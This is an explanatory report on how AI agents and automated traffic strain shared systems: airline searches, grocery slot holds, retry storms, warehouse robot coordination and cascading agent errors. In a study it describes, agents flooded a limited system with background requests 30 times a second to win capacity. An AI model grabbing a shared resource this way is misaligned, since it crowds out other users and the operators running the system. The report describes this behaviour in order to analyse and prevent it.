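| about 10 | mid-1990s | reported | Amadeus, in PhocusWire |
| about 1,000 | 2015 | reported | Amadeus, in PhocusWire |
| 100 to 300 | airlines' own websites, 2019 | reported | IATA |
| 1,000 to over 10,000 | online agencies and comparison sites, 2019 | reported | IATA |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | mid-2026 | reported | OAG, in Burke |
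| about 10,000 | a few years after 2015 | forecast | Amadeus, in PhocusWire |
| over 200,000 | as early as 2025 | forecast | Gibergues, in PhocusWire |
| up to 200,000 | as early as 2026 | forecast | OAG, in Burke |
| about 2,000,000 | by about 2030 | forecast | OAG, in Burke |

The reported figures are estimates, and Burke warns readers not to take OAG's literally. The long rise is still believable because Amadeus's 2015 forecast had come true by 2019 for many agencies and comparison sites.

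The figure of 200,000 has weaker support. Gibergues starts with 20 searches by a person, multiplies by 100 for comparison sites and by 10 for the agencies' own practices, and reaches 20,000. The last factor of ten comes from an assistant running 100 searches a day where a person ran ten. All of this is calculated from assumptions, and the first date forecast for the increase has passed, with OAG still putting the ratio at no more than 20,000 in mid-2026. OAG's forecast isn't independent either, because Burke relies on Gibergues and on Sabre, a rival of Amadeus that sells software for lowering the ratio. Some channels are already far above the average. Travel Weekly's *NDC platform is working to optimize airfare searches* mentions ratios of hundreds of thousands to one in some cases.

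### One ticket and 881,076 fares

Skift's *The High Cost of Infinite Search* reports that Kiruba Shankar, who founded an insurance technology firm, used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to search the Etihad Airways website for a single ticket. The agent pulled 881,076 fare options, covering every date in a month-long range, every stopover and every combination across four routes. Skift puts the usual number of searches for a trip at 10 to 20.

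The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because 881,076 counts the fares returned, and one search can return many fares. But Shankar wasn't collecting data to sell and had no special access, so any customer with a coding agent could do the same.

Live searches cost money because they check rates, availability and rules. In a theoretical model described in Skift's newsletter, the computing for agents' searches cost $35 to $65 per booking, against a commission of $25 to $30. Real costs could be quite different. According to Business Travel News, almost nobody has published a comparison of the costs of human and AI searches.

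### Three hundred slots off sale

A search leaves the record as it was, but a hold takes a slot away from everyone else. Suppose the grocer extends its holds from ten minutes to fifteen to suit slower shoppers, and assistants place 20 holds a minute that each run for the full time. After the first quarter of an hour, holds lapse as fast as new ones begin, and the number in force settles at

20 holds a minute × 15 minutes = 300 slots

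If a store has 400 delivery slots on Friday evening and each shopper's assistant holds three for about 15 minutes to give its owner a choice, seven new shoppers a minute are enough to keep about 300 slots on hold. Other shoppers then see only about 100. Each shopper needs one delivery, so the people holding the 300 slots won't use about 200 of them. Assistants that see few free slots have more reason to hold several, which makes the shortage worse. If an assistant can renew a hold as soon as it lapses, the time limit achieves nothing.

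### How retries keep an overload going

Retrying a failed request is sensible for one program, but retries multiply when several layers of software all do it. Suppose the grocer's slot database is failing. A shopper's assistant tries the ordering page three times. Each time, the ordering page tries the reservation system three times, and for each of those the reservation system tries the database three times. One request has become

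3 × 3 × 3 = 27 attempts

The 27 attempts are the unplanned result of three teams each choosing three, perhaps without knowing about the others. If the language model also starts over twice after the assistant's software has given up, the total is 81.

Tests on a healthy system would barely reveal this. The attempts stop at the first success, so if each fails independently with probability p, the average number is

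(1 − p^27) / (1 − p)

The database receives 1.1 attempts per request when 10% of attempts fail, 2 when 50% fail and 9.4 when 90% fail, so the extra load is greatest when the database is least able to handle it.

In a retry storm, clients keep a system overloaded by repeating requests that failed because of the overload. Suppose the database can handle 1,000 requests a minute and normally receives 600, and an attempt counts as failed if no answer arrives within two seconds. If the database stalls for one minute, about 9,000 attempts are waiting when it recovers, which is nine minutes' work. New requests join the back of the queue, time out and each lead to 27 attempts. The database now receives 16,200 attempts a minute and spends nearly all its time answering senders that have stopped waiting. This overload can continue after the stall until someone intervenes.

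Allowing only one layer to retry would cut the traffic to 1,800 requests a minute, which is still too much. If the grocer also limits retries to one for every ten new requests, the database receives 660 a minute and gradually catches up. It recovers much faster if it discards any attempt more than two seconds old. The drawback is that some requests fail permanently when one more try would have succeeded.

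Search traffic alone may have stopped an airline's system. Ann Cederhall, a travel technology strategist, told Semyvolos that KLM once had to shut down its host system after search traffic pushed it into a continuous loop. This is a recollection from 21 years ago, and it is unclear whether retries were part of the loop.

### Why agents on one model choose alike

Agents that run on the same model often don't act independently, although the clash formula for double bookings assumed that rivals do. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) explains that agents differ only in their model, the software around them and their context (the instructions and information they have received). When all three are similar, agents tend to act alike even if they have a huge range of options.

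In one experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time and asked them to build a computer game together. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, over half the agents that had to make something impressive built one of two kinds of program, although they could talk to each other. Several agents in a writing workshop gave their first story the same title without guidance on the subject.

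Similar behaviour is more damaging when capacity is limited. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with finite bandwidth. Agents that had no other way to coordinate set up background programs that submitted requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic doesn't say how many jobs the system could have accepted, so it's unclear how much useful work the excess requests displaced.

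Incentives also explain part of that result. An agent that sends requests more often than its rivals has an advantage until they all do the same, and people using simple scripts could end up competing in the same way. A shared model makes it more likely that all the agents will discover the tactic at about the same time.

Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than its test agents did, because they will have different contexts and won't all be Claude models. It still expects them to behave much more alike than people in the same situation would, though it reports no human comparison group.

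Suppose 300 assistants are each looking for a convenient slot at the grocer, and ten slots are equally good. If they choose independently, about 30 will try to book each one. If 60% choose six o'clock, 180 assistants will compete for it, and those that miss out may all try the same second choice. The grocer could spread out the requests by offering each assistant a few suitable slots picked at random, but some shoppers would then never see the slot they would prefer.

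Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents agree on protocols, and says the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions, their motivations and the model. The grocer can give its own six agents a common rule, but customers' assistants have less reason to cooperate while the assistant that asks most often gets the slot.

### Quotas and the customers they catch

A quota limits how much of a service one party may use. The grocer should set it per principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for, or a shopper could get a larger share by running more agents. With one hold per household, the seven shoppers a minute from the earlier example would keep 105 slots off sale instead of about 300.

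Travel companies already apply limits of this kind to their business partners. *The look-to-book multiplier* (2026), written by someone who used to manage such limits, describes penalizing and sometimes disconnecting partners that passed a million searches per booking. In one case the writer instead asked for access to the partner's system, found what was inflating the ratio and fixed it. A limit on a whole partner can be unfair to its customers, because one careless user can use up an allowance that thousands share.

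Limits based on request patterns can also block real buyers. Accelya, which sells airline retailing software, told Travel Weekly that its system recognises "garbage requests" and doesn't answer them. Its example was a bot asking for fares between two points over a long series of dates, which its product chief attributed to data farming. But Shankar's agent made much the same kind of request in order to buy a ticket. Schlappig (2026), in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, warns that the ban's broad wording could also affect tools that help travellers find seats to buy with points.

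The grocer would also have hard cases, such as a carer who books for six elderly people or two households that share an address. A softer limit would help. After a certain number of searches, the system could respond more slowly or use stored data, and staff could raise the allowance for anyone with a good reason.

Quotas are easy to evade if one person can open many accounts. With a limit of two holds per account, someone who wants 300 slots needs 150 accounts, and an agent can open those quickly. A grocer can make this harder by tying the quota to a payment card or to the delivery address, which it needs anyway. But shoppers would then have to identify themselves before holding a slot, and some will object. The grocer could instead give all assistants that won't say whom they represent one small shared allowance. This protects the service but leaves honest anonymous shoppers competing with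 the worst-behaved bots.

Charging for holds works even if the grocer can't tell who is behind each account. If each hold required a £2 deposit, refunded on booking, keeping 300 slots off sale with unused holds would cost £40 a minute, however many accounts were involved. But a shopper whose card fails at the last step may lose £2 through no fault of their own, and every deposit adds a payment request that can fail and need a retry.

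Shortening holds to five minutes requires no payment and cuts the number of slots held at once from 300 to 100, if the rate of holds stays the same. However, a shopper who takes six minutes to notice the assistant's message loses the slot.

### Waiting, storing answers and turning requests away

If 600 assistants receive an error at the same moment and all wait 30 seconds, they return together and may overload the service again. If each waits a random time of up to a minute, they return at about ten a second. Programmers usually double the maximum delay after each further failure. Ordinary code should choose the delay, because similar language models may well pick the same "random" number.

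Random delays make assistants wait half a minute on average. An assistant that skips its delay may take the slot while the others wait. The reservation system can prevent this by giving each assistant its own return time and rejecting any request it sends before then.

The grocer could avoid most of the repeated checks for cancelled slots by keeping a waiting list and contacting shoppers itself. Gibergues similarly urges airlines to move beyond systems that rely on constant polling. The grocer would need to offer each slot to one shopper at a time, because alerting all 500 at once would set off another rush.

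Caching means storing an answer and reusing it for later requests. The free slots are the same for every shopper in a delivery area, so the grocer could store one list per area and refresh it every five seconds. For a single area, the database would then be read once every five seconds instead of 50 times a second. Some assistants would try to book a slot that had just been taken, but the gatekeeper would refuse them.

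Airline fares are harder to store because they change often and may be personalised. IATA suggested using stored offers for vague early searches and computing live ones when a traveller seems close to booking. *Amadeus Has an Answer for AI's Infinite Search Problem* (Smith, 2026) reports that Amadeus now takes a similar approach for AI agents, computing likely answers in advance.

Suppliers' own figures for caching vary widely. Burke reports Sabre's claim that its cache lowered look-to-book ratios by up to 28%, with 95% of stored results matching live offers. TPConnects' *Solving the Look to Book Challenge in the Airline Industry* claims a 60% cut in searches at one large carrier. It also lists one channel's ratio falling from 2,000,000:1 to 1,000:1, but doesn't explain how that fits with the 60% figure. A fall that large would far outweigh a tenfold rise in searches, but cuts of 28% and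 60% would not, because they would lower a ratio of 200,000:1 only to 144,000:1 and 80,000:1.

Burke argues that the ratio then becomes misleading. If stored answers cover 99% of 200,000 searches, the airline computes only 2,000 in full, a tenth of the 20,000 it computes today. This assumes that stored answers are good enough for nearly every search, and the case for OAG's product depends on the same assumption.

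Caches create traffic themselves when they fetch new data to stay current. If many stored answers expire together, the refresh requests arrive in a single burst. Madhavan Kasthuri of Sabre told PhocusWire that cache clean-up has to avoid hitting an airline all at once.

A queue works well for a short burst of requests. If 3,000 booking requests arrive at once and the system handles 1,000 a minute, the last one waits three minutes. Software can wait longer than people and take many places in the line, so the grocer should allow one place per shopper. If demand stays above capacity, the queue keeps growing and the system has to turn some requests away, which engineers call load shedding.

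The grocer should shed searches first, then new holds, and only then payments for slots already on hold. It should also reserve part of the database's capacity for its warehouse agents, so that a rush for slots doesn't delay instructions to the robots. The system should refuse requests explicitly. If it ignores a request, as Accelya's does, an agent may assume the message was lost and send it again.

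Shedding costs the grocer sales at its busiest times, and performance statistics can hide the loss. IATA's *Look-to-Book* (2025) proposes new measures, such as offers per order or computing effort per order. Travel Weekly notes that both measures leave out requests an airline chose to ignore. A grocer using these measures could appear more efficient by turning away real customers, so it should also count how many identified shoppers it refused and how many of them gave up.

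## Robots sharing a warehouse floor

An overloaded reservation system can refuse a request, but a robot in an aisle takes up space until it can get out. The fleet manager therefore has to decide where each robot will be before it moves.

### From a task to a route

Suppose a shopper at the invented grocer orders oat milk. The warehouse management system issues a task to bring a crate from aisle 14 to packing station 3, and the robot-dispatch agent gives the task a priority. The fleet manager chooses a nearby free robot with enough charge and finds a route on its map of the floor. It sends the robot the first part of the route, tracks the robot's reported position, and sends the next part as the way ahead clears.

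*Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (VDA, 2026) is a specification from the German car industry's association, known as VDA 5050. The minimum tasks it lists for a fleet manager include directing the robots, communicating with doors and lifts, and clearing deadlocks.

Finding a route for one robot is easy, but 200 robots need routes that keep them from colliding. Engineers call this problem multi-agent path finding, and they usually simplify it by dividing the floor into cells and time into steps. *Stress-Relief Annealing* (2026) gives the standard rules. At each step, a robot either stays in its cell or moves to a neighbouring one. Two robots cannot be in the same cell at the same step, and they cannot swap cells, because they would have to pass through each other.

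*Multi-Robot Coordination and Layout Design for Automated Warehousing* (2023) describes the basic version of the problem, in which each robot has one goal and stays there once it arrives. A warehouse needs the "lifelong" version, in which robots keep receiving new goals and the aim is to maximise throughput, the number of tasks completed in a given time.

### Reserving cells for moments in time

Prioritised planning is one of the simplest methods. The fleet manager ranks the robots and plans their paths one at a time. The top-ranked robot gets its shortest path, and the fleet manager reserves each cell on it for the step when the robot will be there. Each later robot has to wait or go round to avoid the existing reservations, and the fleet manager then reserves its path too.

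Take a one-lane aisle of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, with walls at both ends and a side bay next to cell 4 that holds one robot. Robot A is in cell 1 and has to reach cell 5. Robot B is in cell 5 and has to reach cell 1. Their shortest paths would collide in cell 3 at step 2. If A ranks first, it gets its shortest path and B has to use the bay:

| Step | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cell 1 | cell 5 |
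| 1 | cell 2 | cell 4 |
| 2 | cell 3 | bay |
| 3 | cell 4 | bay |
| 4 | cell 5 | cell 4 |
| 5 | cell 5 | cell 3 |
| 6 | cell 5 | cell 2 |
| 7 | cell 5 | cell 1 |

B takes seven steps instead of four, but both robots arrive. If B ranks first, it reserves cells 4, 3, 2 and 1 in turn, and A cannot reach the bay before B comes through. The method then finds no path for A, even though ranking A first solves the problem.

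Bad rankings are common on a crowded floor. In *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) simulated 120 robots on two warehouse maps. Their software tried five random rankings each time it planned and kept the best. On both maps, at least 88% of the initial plans still left at least one robot without a clear path, and the software had to repair them.

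The schedule also depends on each robot being on time. If A's wheels slip and it reaches cell 4 one step late, it arrives just as B comes out of the bay. A fleet manager can prevent this by enforcing the order in which robots use a cell as well as the times, so that B stays in the bay until A reports leaving cell 4.

New tasks arrive constantly, so there is little point in planning a whole shift in advance. In *Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Large-Scale Warehouses*, Li, Tinka and colleagues (2020) resolved collisions only within a short window of time and replanned as the robots moved. Their method handled up to 1,000 simulated robots, enough to fill 38.9% of the free cells. But a short window can miss conflicts further ahead. Suppose two robots are about to enter a 30-cell aisle with no passing bay from opposite ends. They would meet at step 15, so a fleet manager that plans only ten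 steps ahead finds no conflict and sends both in.

### Four conditions for deadlock

Two robots deadlock when they meet and each waits for the cell that the other occupies. A deadlock requires four conditions to hold at once, so removing any one of them prevents or ends it.

| Condition | In the aisle | A way to remove it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion: only one party can use each resource | A cell holds one robot | Build a second lane | Less room for shelves |
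| Hold and wait: a party keeps what it has while it waits for more | Each robot stays in its cell while waiting for the next | Make a robot reserve the whole aisle before it enters | Other robots queue outside |
| No preemption: nobody can take a resource from the party holding it | Neither robot has to give up its cell | Order one robot to reverse out | The space behind it has to be clear |
| Circular wait: the waiting parties form a loop | A waits for B's cell and B waits for A's | Make the aisle one-way | Longer trips |

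Once our two robots have met, the only remedy that works is to reverse one of them. If B backs out, A can continue, and B can enter once the aisle is empty. The other remedies have to be in place before the robots meet.

VDA uses advance reservation for areas where overlapping zones each require permission. A robot must get permission for every zone it needs before it enters the area, so it can't stop halfway and block others while waiting for the remaining permissions.

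In simulations for *The Study of Highway for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding*, Li and Sun (2023) encouraged robots to travel in the same direction and found far fewer deadlocks and changes of route on dense floors. The fleet manager also needed much less time to calculate routes. One-way aisles can still deadlock if four of them form a ring and robots fill every cell of it, because each robot may wait for the one in front to move. The fleet manager can avoid this by always keeping at least one cell in the ring empty.

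### When the remedy causes livelock

Suppose the grocer's fleet manager orders any robot that has been stuck for ten seconds to reverse out, wait five seconds and try again. The two robots in the aisle reverse and wait at the same time, then meet again in the middle. This is called livelock, and it could continue until their batteries run low.

Having each robot wait a random time would usually break the pattern. A more dependable rule is to let the robot with the lower number continue while the other reverses. A robot with a high number might then give way all day, so the fleet manager should raise a robot's priority the longer it waits.

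Changing priorities can also cause livelock. Suppose B has begun to reverse when the dispatch agent marks B's crate as urgent. The fleet manager then tells B to go forward and A to reverse. A minute later A's order is late too, and the fleet manager switches the instructions again. To prevent this, the fleet manager should stick to its decision until one robot has left the aisle, even if the dispatch agent changes the priorities.

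Livelock is harder to notice than deadlock because the robots keep moving and report no faults. An alarm triggered by stationary robots will not detect it. The grocer should also watch how long each task has been open and how many tasks the fleet completes.

### When more robots do less work

Adding robots to a warehouse can reduce the total work done, because each extra robot makes others wait. Zheng, Ma and colleagues, some of whom work for the warehouse automation company Symbotic, measured this on a map shaped like one of the company's warehouses. Obstacles fill 56.6% of the map, and robots have to pass through small cross-aisles. With one random ranking per plan, 80 robots completed about 1,269 tasks in 800 time steps, while 100 robots completed 1,085 and 120 completed only 716.

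Going from 80 to 120 robots increases the fleet by 50%, so total output falls if output per robot drops by more than a third. On this map, output per robot dropped by 62%, from 15.9 tasks to 6.0. On a more open map based on an Amazon warehouse, it dropped by 43%, and total output fell by 15%.

Results from the 100-robot runs on the Symbotic map also varied widely, although the runs differed only in the robots' starting positions and assigned tasks. The average was 10.9 tasks per robot with a standard deviation of 4.7, compared with a standard deviation of 0.7 for 80 robots. This suggests that some runs jammed while others flowed freely. A real warehouse near that density might run smoothly one day and jam the next with the same fleet, so one successful day of testing would be weak evidence of reliability.

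At the invented grocer, the dispatch agent might respond to late orders by sending out every idle robot. If the aisles are already full, the extra robots delay orders further, which prompts the agent to send more. As in a retry storm, the response to the overload prolongs it. The fleet manager should therefore limit the number of robots in each part of the floor and hold the rest outside, whatever the dispatch agent requests.

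No single density suits every warehouse. On the open map, with a better way of ranking robots, the total kept rising up to 120 robots. The simulations also used randomly generated tasks and robots that moved in step, so the grocer would have to find its own limit by gradually adding robots to its floor.

### Why a distant planner cannot be the last defence

A robot travelling at speed v keeps moving for a delay t before it brakes at a rate a. Its stopping distance is

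vt + v²/2a

A robot moving at 2 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² travels 1 m while braking. A delay of 0.2 seconds before braking adds 0.4 m, for a total of 1.4 m. With a one-second delay, the total is 3 m. Two such robots meeting head-on each need that distance, so they have to start reacting when they are 2.8 m apart with the shorter delay and 6 m apart with the longer one.

An onboard controller can read a scanner and brake within a short, predictable time. A remote fleet manager takes longer because it has to receive the robot's position over the wireless network, detect the danger and send a command back. A language-model agent would be slower still. Sreenivasa measured a median reply time of 2.7 seconds for customer-service agents. With that delay, the robot would travel 5.4 m before it started to brake and 6.4 m before it stopped.

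The command may also never arrive. VDA designed its interface on the assumption that wireless messages can get lost. The fleet manager releases part of each route for the robot to drive now and keeps planning the rest. It can't change a released section and must treat it as already driven. It can send a cancellation, but VDA considers that unreliable too. A robot that loses its connection continues to the end of the released section.

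If the grocer releases 20 m of route at a time, a disconnected robot could drive 20 m towards a fallen pallet that the rest of the system has already recorded. Releasing 5 m at a time reduces that risk, but the robots will brake more often when the next section arrives late.

The planner also relies only on its map, which may not include a dropped tin or a technician who has just stepped into the aisle. Each robot therefore needs, as a last defence, its own certified protective stop that works without the planner or the network. But a robot travelling at 2 m/s can't stop in time if shelves hide a crossing until it is 1 m away. At 1 m/s, with the same 0.2-second delay, it needs only 0.45 m to stop, so the fleet manager should slow robots down before blind corners.

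### The fires at Erith and Andover

On 16 July 2021, three robots collided on the storage grid of an Ocado grocery warehouse in Erith, London, and caused a fire. According to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021), nobody was injured, the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid and the site was operating again two days later. The trade magazine The Grocer reported that around 800 staff evacuated the building and 100 firefighters attended with 15 engines. The site handled about 150,000 orders a week, and Ocado had to cancel or divert thousands of them.

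Ocado Group did not say why the robots collided. The day after the fire, Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado's Erith CFC* (2021) reported that the fire brigade considered the cause unclear. No investigation report appears to be public, possibly because the brigade charges for such reports. London Fire Brigade (2022) said it did not release investigation reports under freedom of information law when it responded to a request about a different fire.

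The Erith collision could have come from a planning error, a mechanical fault or a robot that had lost track of its position. It is therefore weak evidence about coordination software and no evidence about language-model agents, which came into use later. It does show that a collision between robots can endanger hundreds of people elsewhere in the building.

Ocado's earlier fire, at Andover in February 2019, did not involve a collision. BBC News' *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault* reports that a fault in a battery charging unit set fire to the plastic lid of a robot. According to Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019), the automatic detection system missed the fire, and an engineer noticed it about half an hour after it started. Staff tried to put it out themselves and turned the sprinklers off for five minutes. They called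 the fire service about an hour after the fire started, and the building was a total loss.

Ocado then removed the plastic lids and added heat sensors and more smoke detectors, according to BBC News. The company credited fire measures, many of them introduced after a 2019 safety review, with containing the damage at Erith. The two fires differed in too many ways to show how much those measures helped. Still, a grocer that can't rule out every collision also needs to keep a fire in one robot from destroying the warehouse.

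### Robots from several makers

A warehouse may buy its crate carriers from one company and its pallet movers from another. VDA 5050 gives these robots a common format for orders, positions and faults, so one fleet manager can direct them all. When VDA (2026) released version 3.0 in April, it said the interface now took account of robots that navigate freely, meaning they plan their own paths.

Free navigation makes shared areas harder to control, so the specification includes zones that a robot may enter only with permission. The robot sends a request and stays out if no answer arrives in time. Permission can have an expiry time, but the robot may still be in the zone when that time passes, unlike a delivery slot, which is free as soon as a hold on it expires. The fleet manager can withdraw permission early but must treat it as valid until the robot confirms the withdrawal.

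VDA 5050 requires the fleet manager to resolve deadlocks but leaves the method to whoever builds it, along with routing, priorities and the handling of congestion. One product that follows the interface exactly might therefore jam where another doesn't. The specification also sets no safety requirements. Robots must still comply with local safety standards, according to *What is the VDA 5050?* by KIT, the university in Karlsruhe that oversees the specification's development.

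VDA 5050 connects robots to a fleet manager but doesn't connect fleet managers to each other. Suppose the grocer hires cleaning robots that come with their own fleet manager. Each fleet manager keeps its own list of reservations, so both may reserve the same cell for the same moment, as with the double-booked delivery slot, and send two robots there at once.

Open-RMF, an open-source project, is meant to solve this with a shared traffic schedule. Each fleet's software posts its robots' planned routes, and if two routes conflict, the fleets' software negotiates a change. How well this works depends on how much control each maker allows. Some fleets accept new routes, some can only pause and resume, and some only report where their robots are. If two fleets only report positions, Open-RMF can't make either give way, so the grocer would have to keep them in separate areas or run them at different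 times. Even with a shared schedule, each robot still needs its own sensors and brakes.

### Planners that learn from traffic

Zheng, Ma and colleagues also trained a neural network, by trial and error in simulation, to choose the ranking for prioritised planning. A conventional planner still worked out the collision-free paths. This division is sensible for safety because the network doesn't directly control the robots' movements, although a poor ranking can slow them down.

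The network's rankings raised throughput by an average of 25% compared with random ones. But random ranking is a weak baseline, and stronger conventional methods did much better at some fleet sizes. The table shows tasks completed on the Symbotic map.

| Method | 80 robots | 100 robots | 120 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rankings, best of five | 1,321 | 1,139 | 985 |
| Conventional search for a ranking | 1,666 | 1,404 | 211 |
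| Fast initial plan, then improvements | 1,303 | 1,373 | 1,206 |
| Learned rankings, best of five | 1,470 | 1,538 | 1,357 |

With 80 robots, conventional search completed 13% more tasks than the learned method, but its performance collapsed with 120. This was partly because every method had only one second to compute each plan, and the search ran out of time. The drop might be smaller in a warehouse with faster computers.

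The researchers also compared the methods when each used the fleet size and planning window that suited it best. The learned method completed 1,740 tasks on the Symbotic map, 4% more than the 1,666 completed by conventional search. On the Amazon map, it beat the best alternative by 6%. For a warehouse that can choose its fleet size, these gains are a better guide than the 25% figure. The learned method is more valuable where the floor is already overcrowded.

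Amazon Robotics has trained models on the movements of hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots. *DeepFleet* (2025) compares four designs by how well they predict the next 60 seconds on floors left out of the training data. The best design for predicting positions was off by 8.7 m on average, even after correction for differences in timing. Its estimate of the share of time that robots lose to traffic was off by 3.4%. A design that treated the floor as an image had errors of 25 m and 187% on the same measures, and its predicted robot positions made large jumps from one second to the next.

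These tests measured prediction, and no model controlled a robot. A forecast that misplaces a robot by 8.7 m may help a fleet manager avoid congestion, but it is too inaccurate to prevent collisions between robots that need 2.8 m to stop. When Amazon announced its millionth robot, it said a new AI model "will improve" the fleet's travel efficiency by 10%. The tests can't confirm that figure because they did not measure whether better forecasts shortened trips.

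### Language models directing robots

In *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*, Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026) used a language model to direct 20 simulated robots. An operator typed a command such as "Move cargo from Security to Admin", the model turned it into a structured plan that named the robots and their destinations, and conventional software calculated the routes. The paper cites a 2024 study in which language models failed to solve path-finding problems directly on maps of rooms and mazes. Models have improved a lot since then, but a warehouse still gains little by using one for a calculation that ordinary software does quickly.

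Dividing the work this way allowed other mistakes. In 3 of 13 runs, the saved plan sent a second robot to a pickup that already had one. In two more runs, a software rule recorded correcting this kind of mistake. At the grocer, the unneeded robot would add to the crowding in the aisle.

Two robots with different cargo could also end up with the same destination. In both of the early runs with a shared drop-off point, the fleet completed only eight of its nine tasks. The researchers then added a rule that moved the two destinations 0.75 m to either side of the point, and the fleet completed all nine tasks in each of the three later runs. They had also changed other parts of the software, so the rule may not fully account for the improvement.

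In another case, the operator asked for a column, but the model lined the robots up side by side, with 4.5 m between the outermost ones. The plan passed its validity check because its format was correct. The robots formed the line, and the route planner then found no path for a group that wide. In an open area, the robots might have driven off in the wrong formation.

The models also scored well on a separate test with some of the same weakness. The best model passed 95% of the time on 44 kinds of command. One of those commands specified exact coordinates, but the test didn't check whether the model used them.

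The researchers compared the models with a fixed script that assigned the robots in advance. On a mission with five tasks, the script took an average of 204 seconds of simulated time, a small model took 252 and a much larger one took 260. The software versions differed between runs, so the gap is only a rough measure. A script can't interpret a new command, which is the main reason to use a language model. For the grocer's routine crate movements, the warehouse management system already supplies the pickup and the destination, so putting a language model between that system and the robots would probably add delay and errors for little benefit.

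In one of the most worrying failures, the path planner, which is conventional software, reported "All agents arrived" while one of the requested robots was still at its starting position. An earlier replanning step had dropped that robot from the list, so the planner checked only the others. Tuzov and colleagues recommend reporting separately which robots the operator requested, which the planner included or skipped, and which arrived. The grocer's fleet manager could then compare the arrivals with the original request and keep the task open until the missing robot arrives or someone changes the request.

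## How one agent's error spreads to other systems

When the path planner wrongly reported that every robot had arrived, any system that trusted the report would have treated the task as finished. A cascading failure is a failure in one component that causes failures in others that depend on it. It can begin when a component stops working or when it keeps working but supplies a wrong value. Wrong values are often harder to catch because they don't set off an alarm.

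### One wrong count

In the hypothetical grocer's warehouse, the oat milk shelf is empty when a supplier delivers four cases of 12 cartons. The stock agent misreads the delivery note as 40 cases and records 480 cartons instead of 48. Four other agents then act on that record.

| Agent | What it sees | Why that looks valid | What it does | A check that would catch the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
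| Stock agent | A delivery note that it reads as 40 cases | The format is correct and the supplier does ship such quantities | Records 480 cartons | Compare the note with the purchase order, which was for four cases |
| Customer-order agent | 480 cartons available | The record is official and the in-stock check passes | Confirms orders for 130 cartons and books delivery slots for them | Sell only what staff or robots have scanned onto the shelf |
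| Restocking agent | 12 days' supply at 40 cartons a day | The rule is to reorder below two days' supply | Cancels the next supplier order | Query any product whose supply suddenly jumps |
| Pricing agent | Far more oat milk than usual | Discounts are the normal way to clear a surplus | Cuts the price by a third | Require a recent count before a large discount |
| Robot-dispatch agent | Picking tasks for 130 cartons | Every task matches a paid order and a stocked shelf | Keeps sending robots after the shelf is empty | Treat two failed picks in a row as a sign of a wrong count |

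The shelf holds 48 cartons, so the grocer can't deliver 82 of the 130 it has sold. The gatekeeper that prevents double bookings doesn't help, because it checks each command against the stock record, which is wrong.

The effects of the error also make it look more credible. A manager who questions the 480 cartons will find a discount and a cancelled supplier order, as expected with a surplus, but both came from the misread note. A robot's failed pick is the first evidence from the shelf. It reaches the robot-dispatch agent, which can read the stock record but not change it. Even after someone corrects the count, the discount continues and the supplier order stays cancelled until somebody reverses them.

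### When errors multiply

A simple model shows when an error dies out. Suppose each wrong output reaches four agents, as the stock count did, and each of them has a 40% chance of passing the error on. Every error then causes, on average,

4 × 0.4 = 1.6 more errors

After four steps there are about 16 errors in total, and the number keeps growing until it runs out of systems to affect. If only 20% pass the error on, each one causes 0.8 more. The new errors shrink at every step, and the total settles at about

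1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

including the original. These are averages. Even at 1.6, about 23% of errors die out by luck.

The model assumes that agents check the information independently, so one agent's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. This assumption fails when agents run on the same AI model, because they tend to make the same mistakes as well as the same choices. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call this monoculture collapse in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They also describe conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of evaluating them independently.

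Suppose, as an extreme case, that every agent misses the same 20% of errors and catches the rest. An error still causes 0.8 new errors on average at the first step. But if the first four agents miss an error, so does every agent they pass it to, and it causes 4 new errors at the first step, 16 at the second and 64 at the third. The average at the third step is then 12.8 new errors, compared with 0.5 if the agents' checks were independent. Real agents fall somewhere between these two cases, so a grocer that measures each agent's catch rate separately will underestimate the worst cascades.

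*From Spark to Fire* (2026) fitted a related model to teams of language-model agents. In a simplified version, errors grow at first if

βρ > δ

Here β is the rate at which an error crosses each connection in a round, δ is the share of affected agents that recover in a round, and ρ measures how connected the team is. If every agent feeds four others, ρ is 4. The fitted curves closely followed the measured spread. Errors spread quickly in teams that were highly connected or relied on a hub.

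This version also accounts for the time needed to correct an error. If β is 5% an hour at the grocer and ρ is 4, the left side is 0.2. The number of affected agents grows if 10% of them recover each hour, but shrinks if 25% do. Finding errors sooner can therefore stop the spread even if no agent gets better at rejecting them.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

An outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, lasted more than 14 hours and began when two automated processes updated the same addresses, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. DynamoDB is a database service that many of Amazon's other services rely on. Programs find it through DNS, which translates internet names into numerical addresses. In the Northern Virginia region, a program called the DNS Planner regularly produced plans for which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program,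 the DNS Enactor, applied the plans. The copies ran independently in separate locations so that updates could continue if one failed.

One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use and began updating addresses, but was delayed for an unusually long time. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans. A second Enactor applied one of them and started deleting plans that were far out of date. At that moment, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and, relying on a check that was no longer valid, replaced the new plan with its old one. Race conditions like this also cause double bookings.

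The second Enactor then deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and this removed every address for the service. The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

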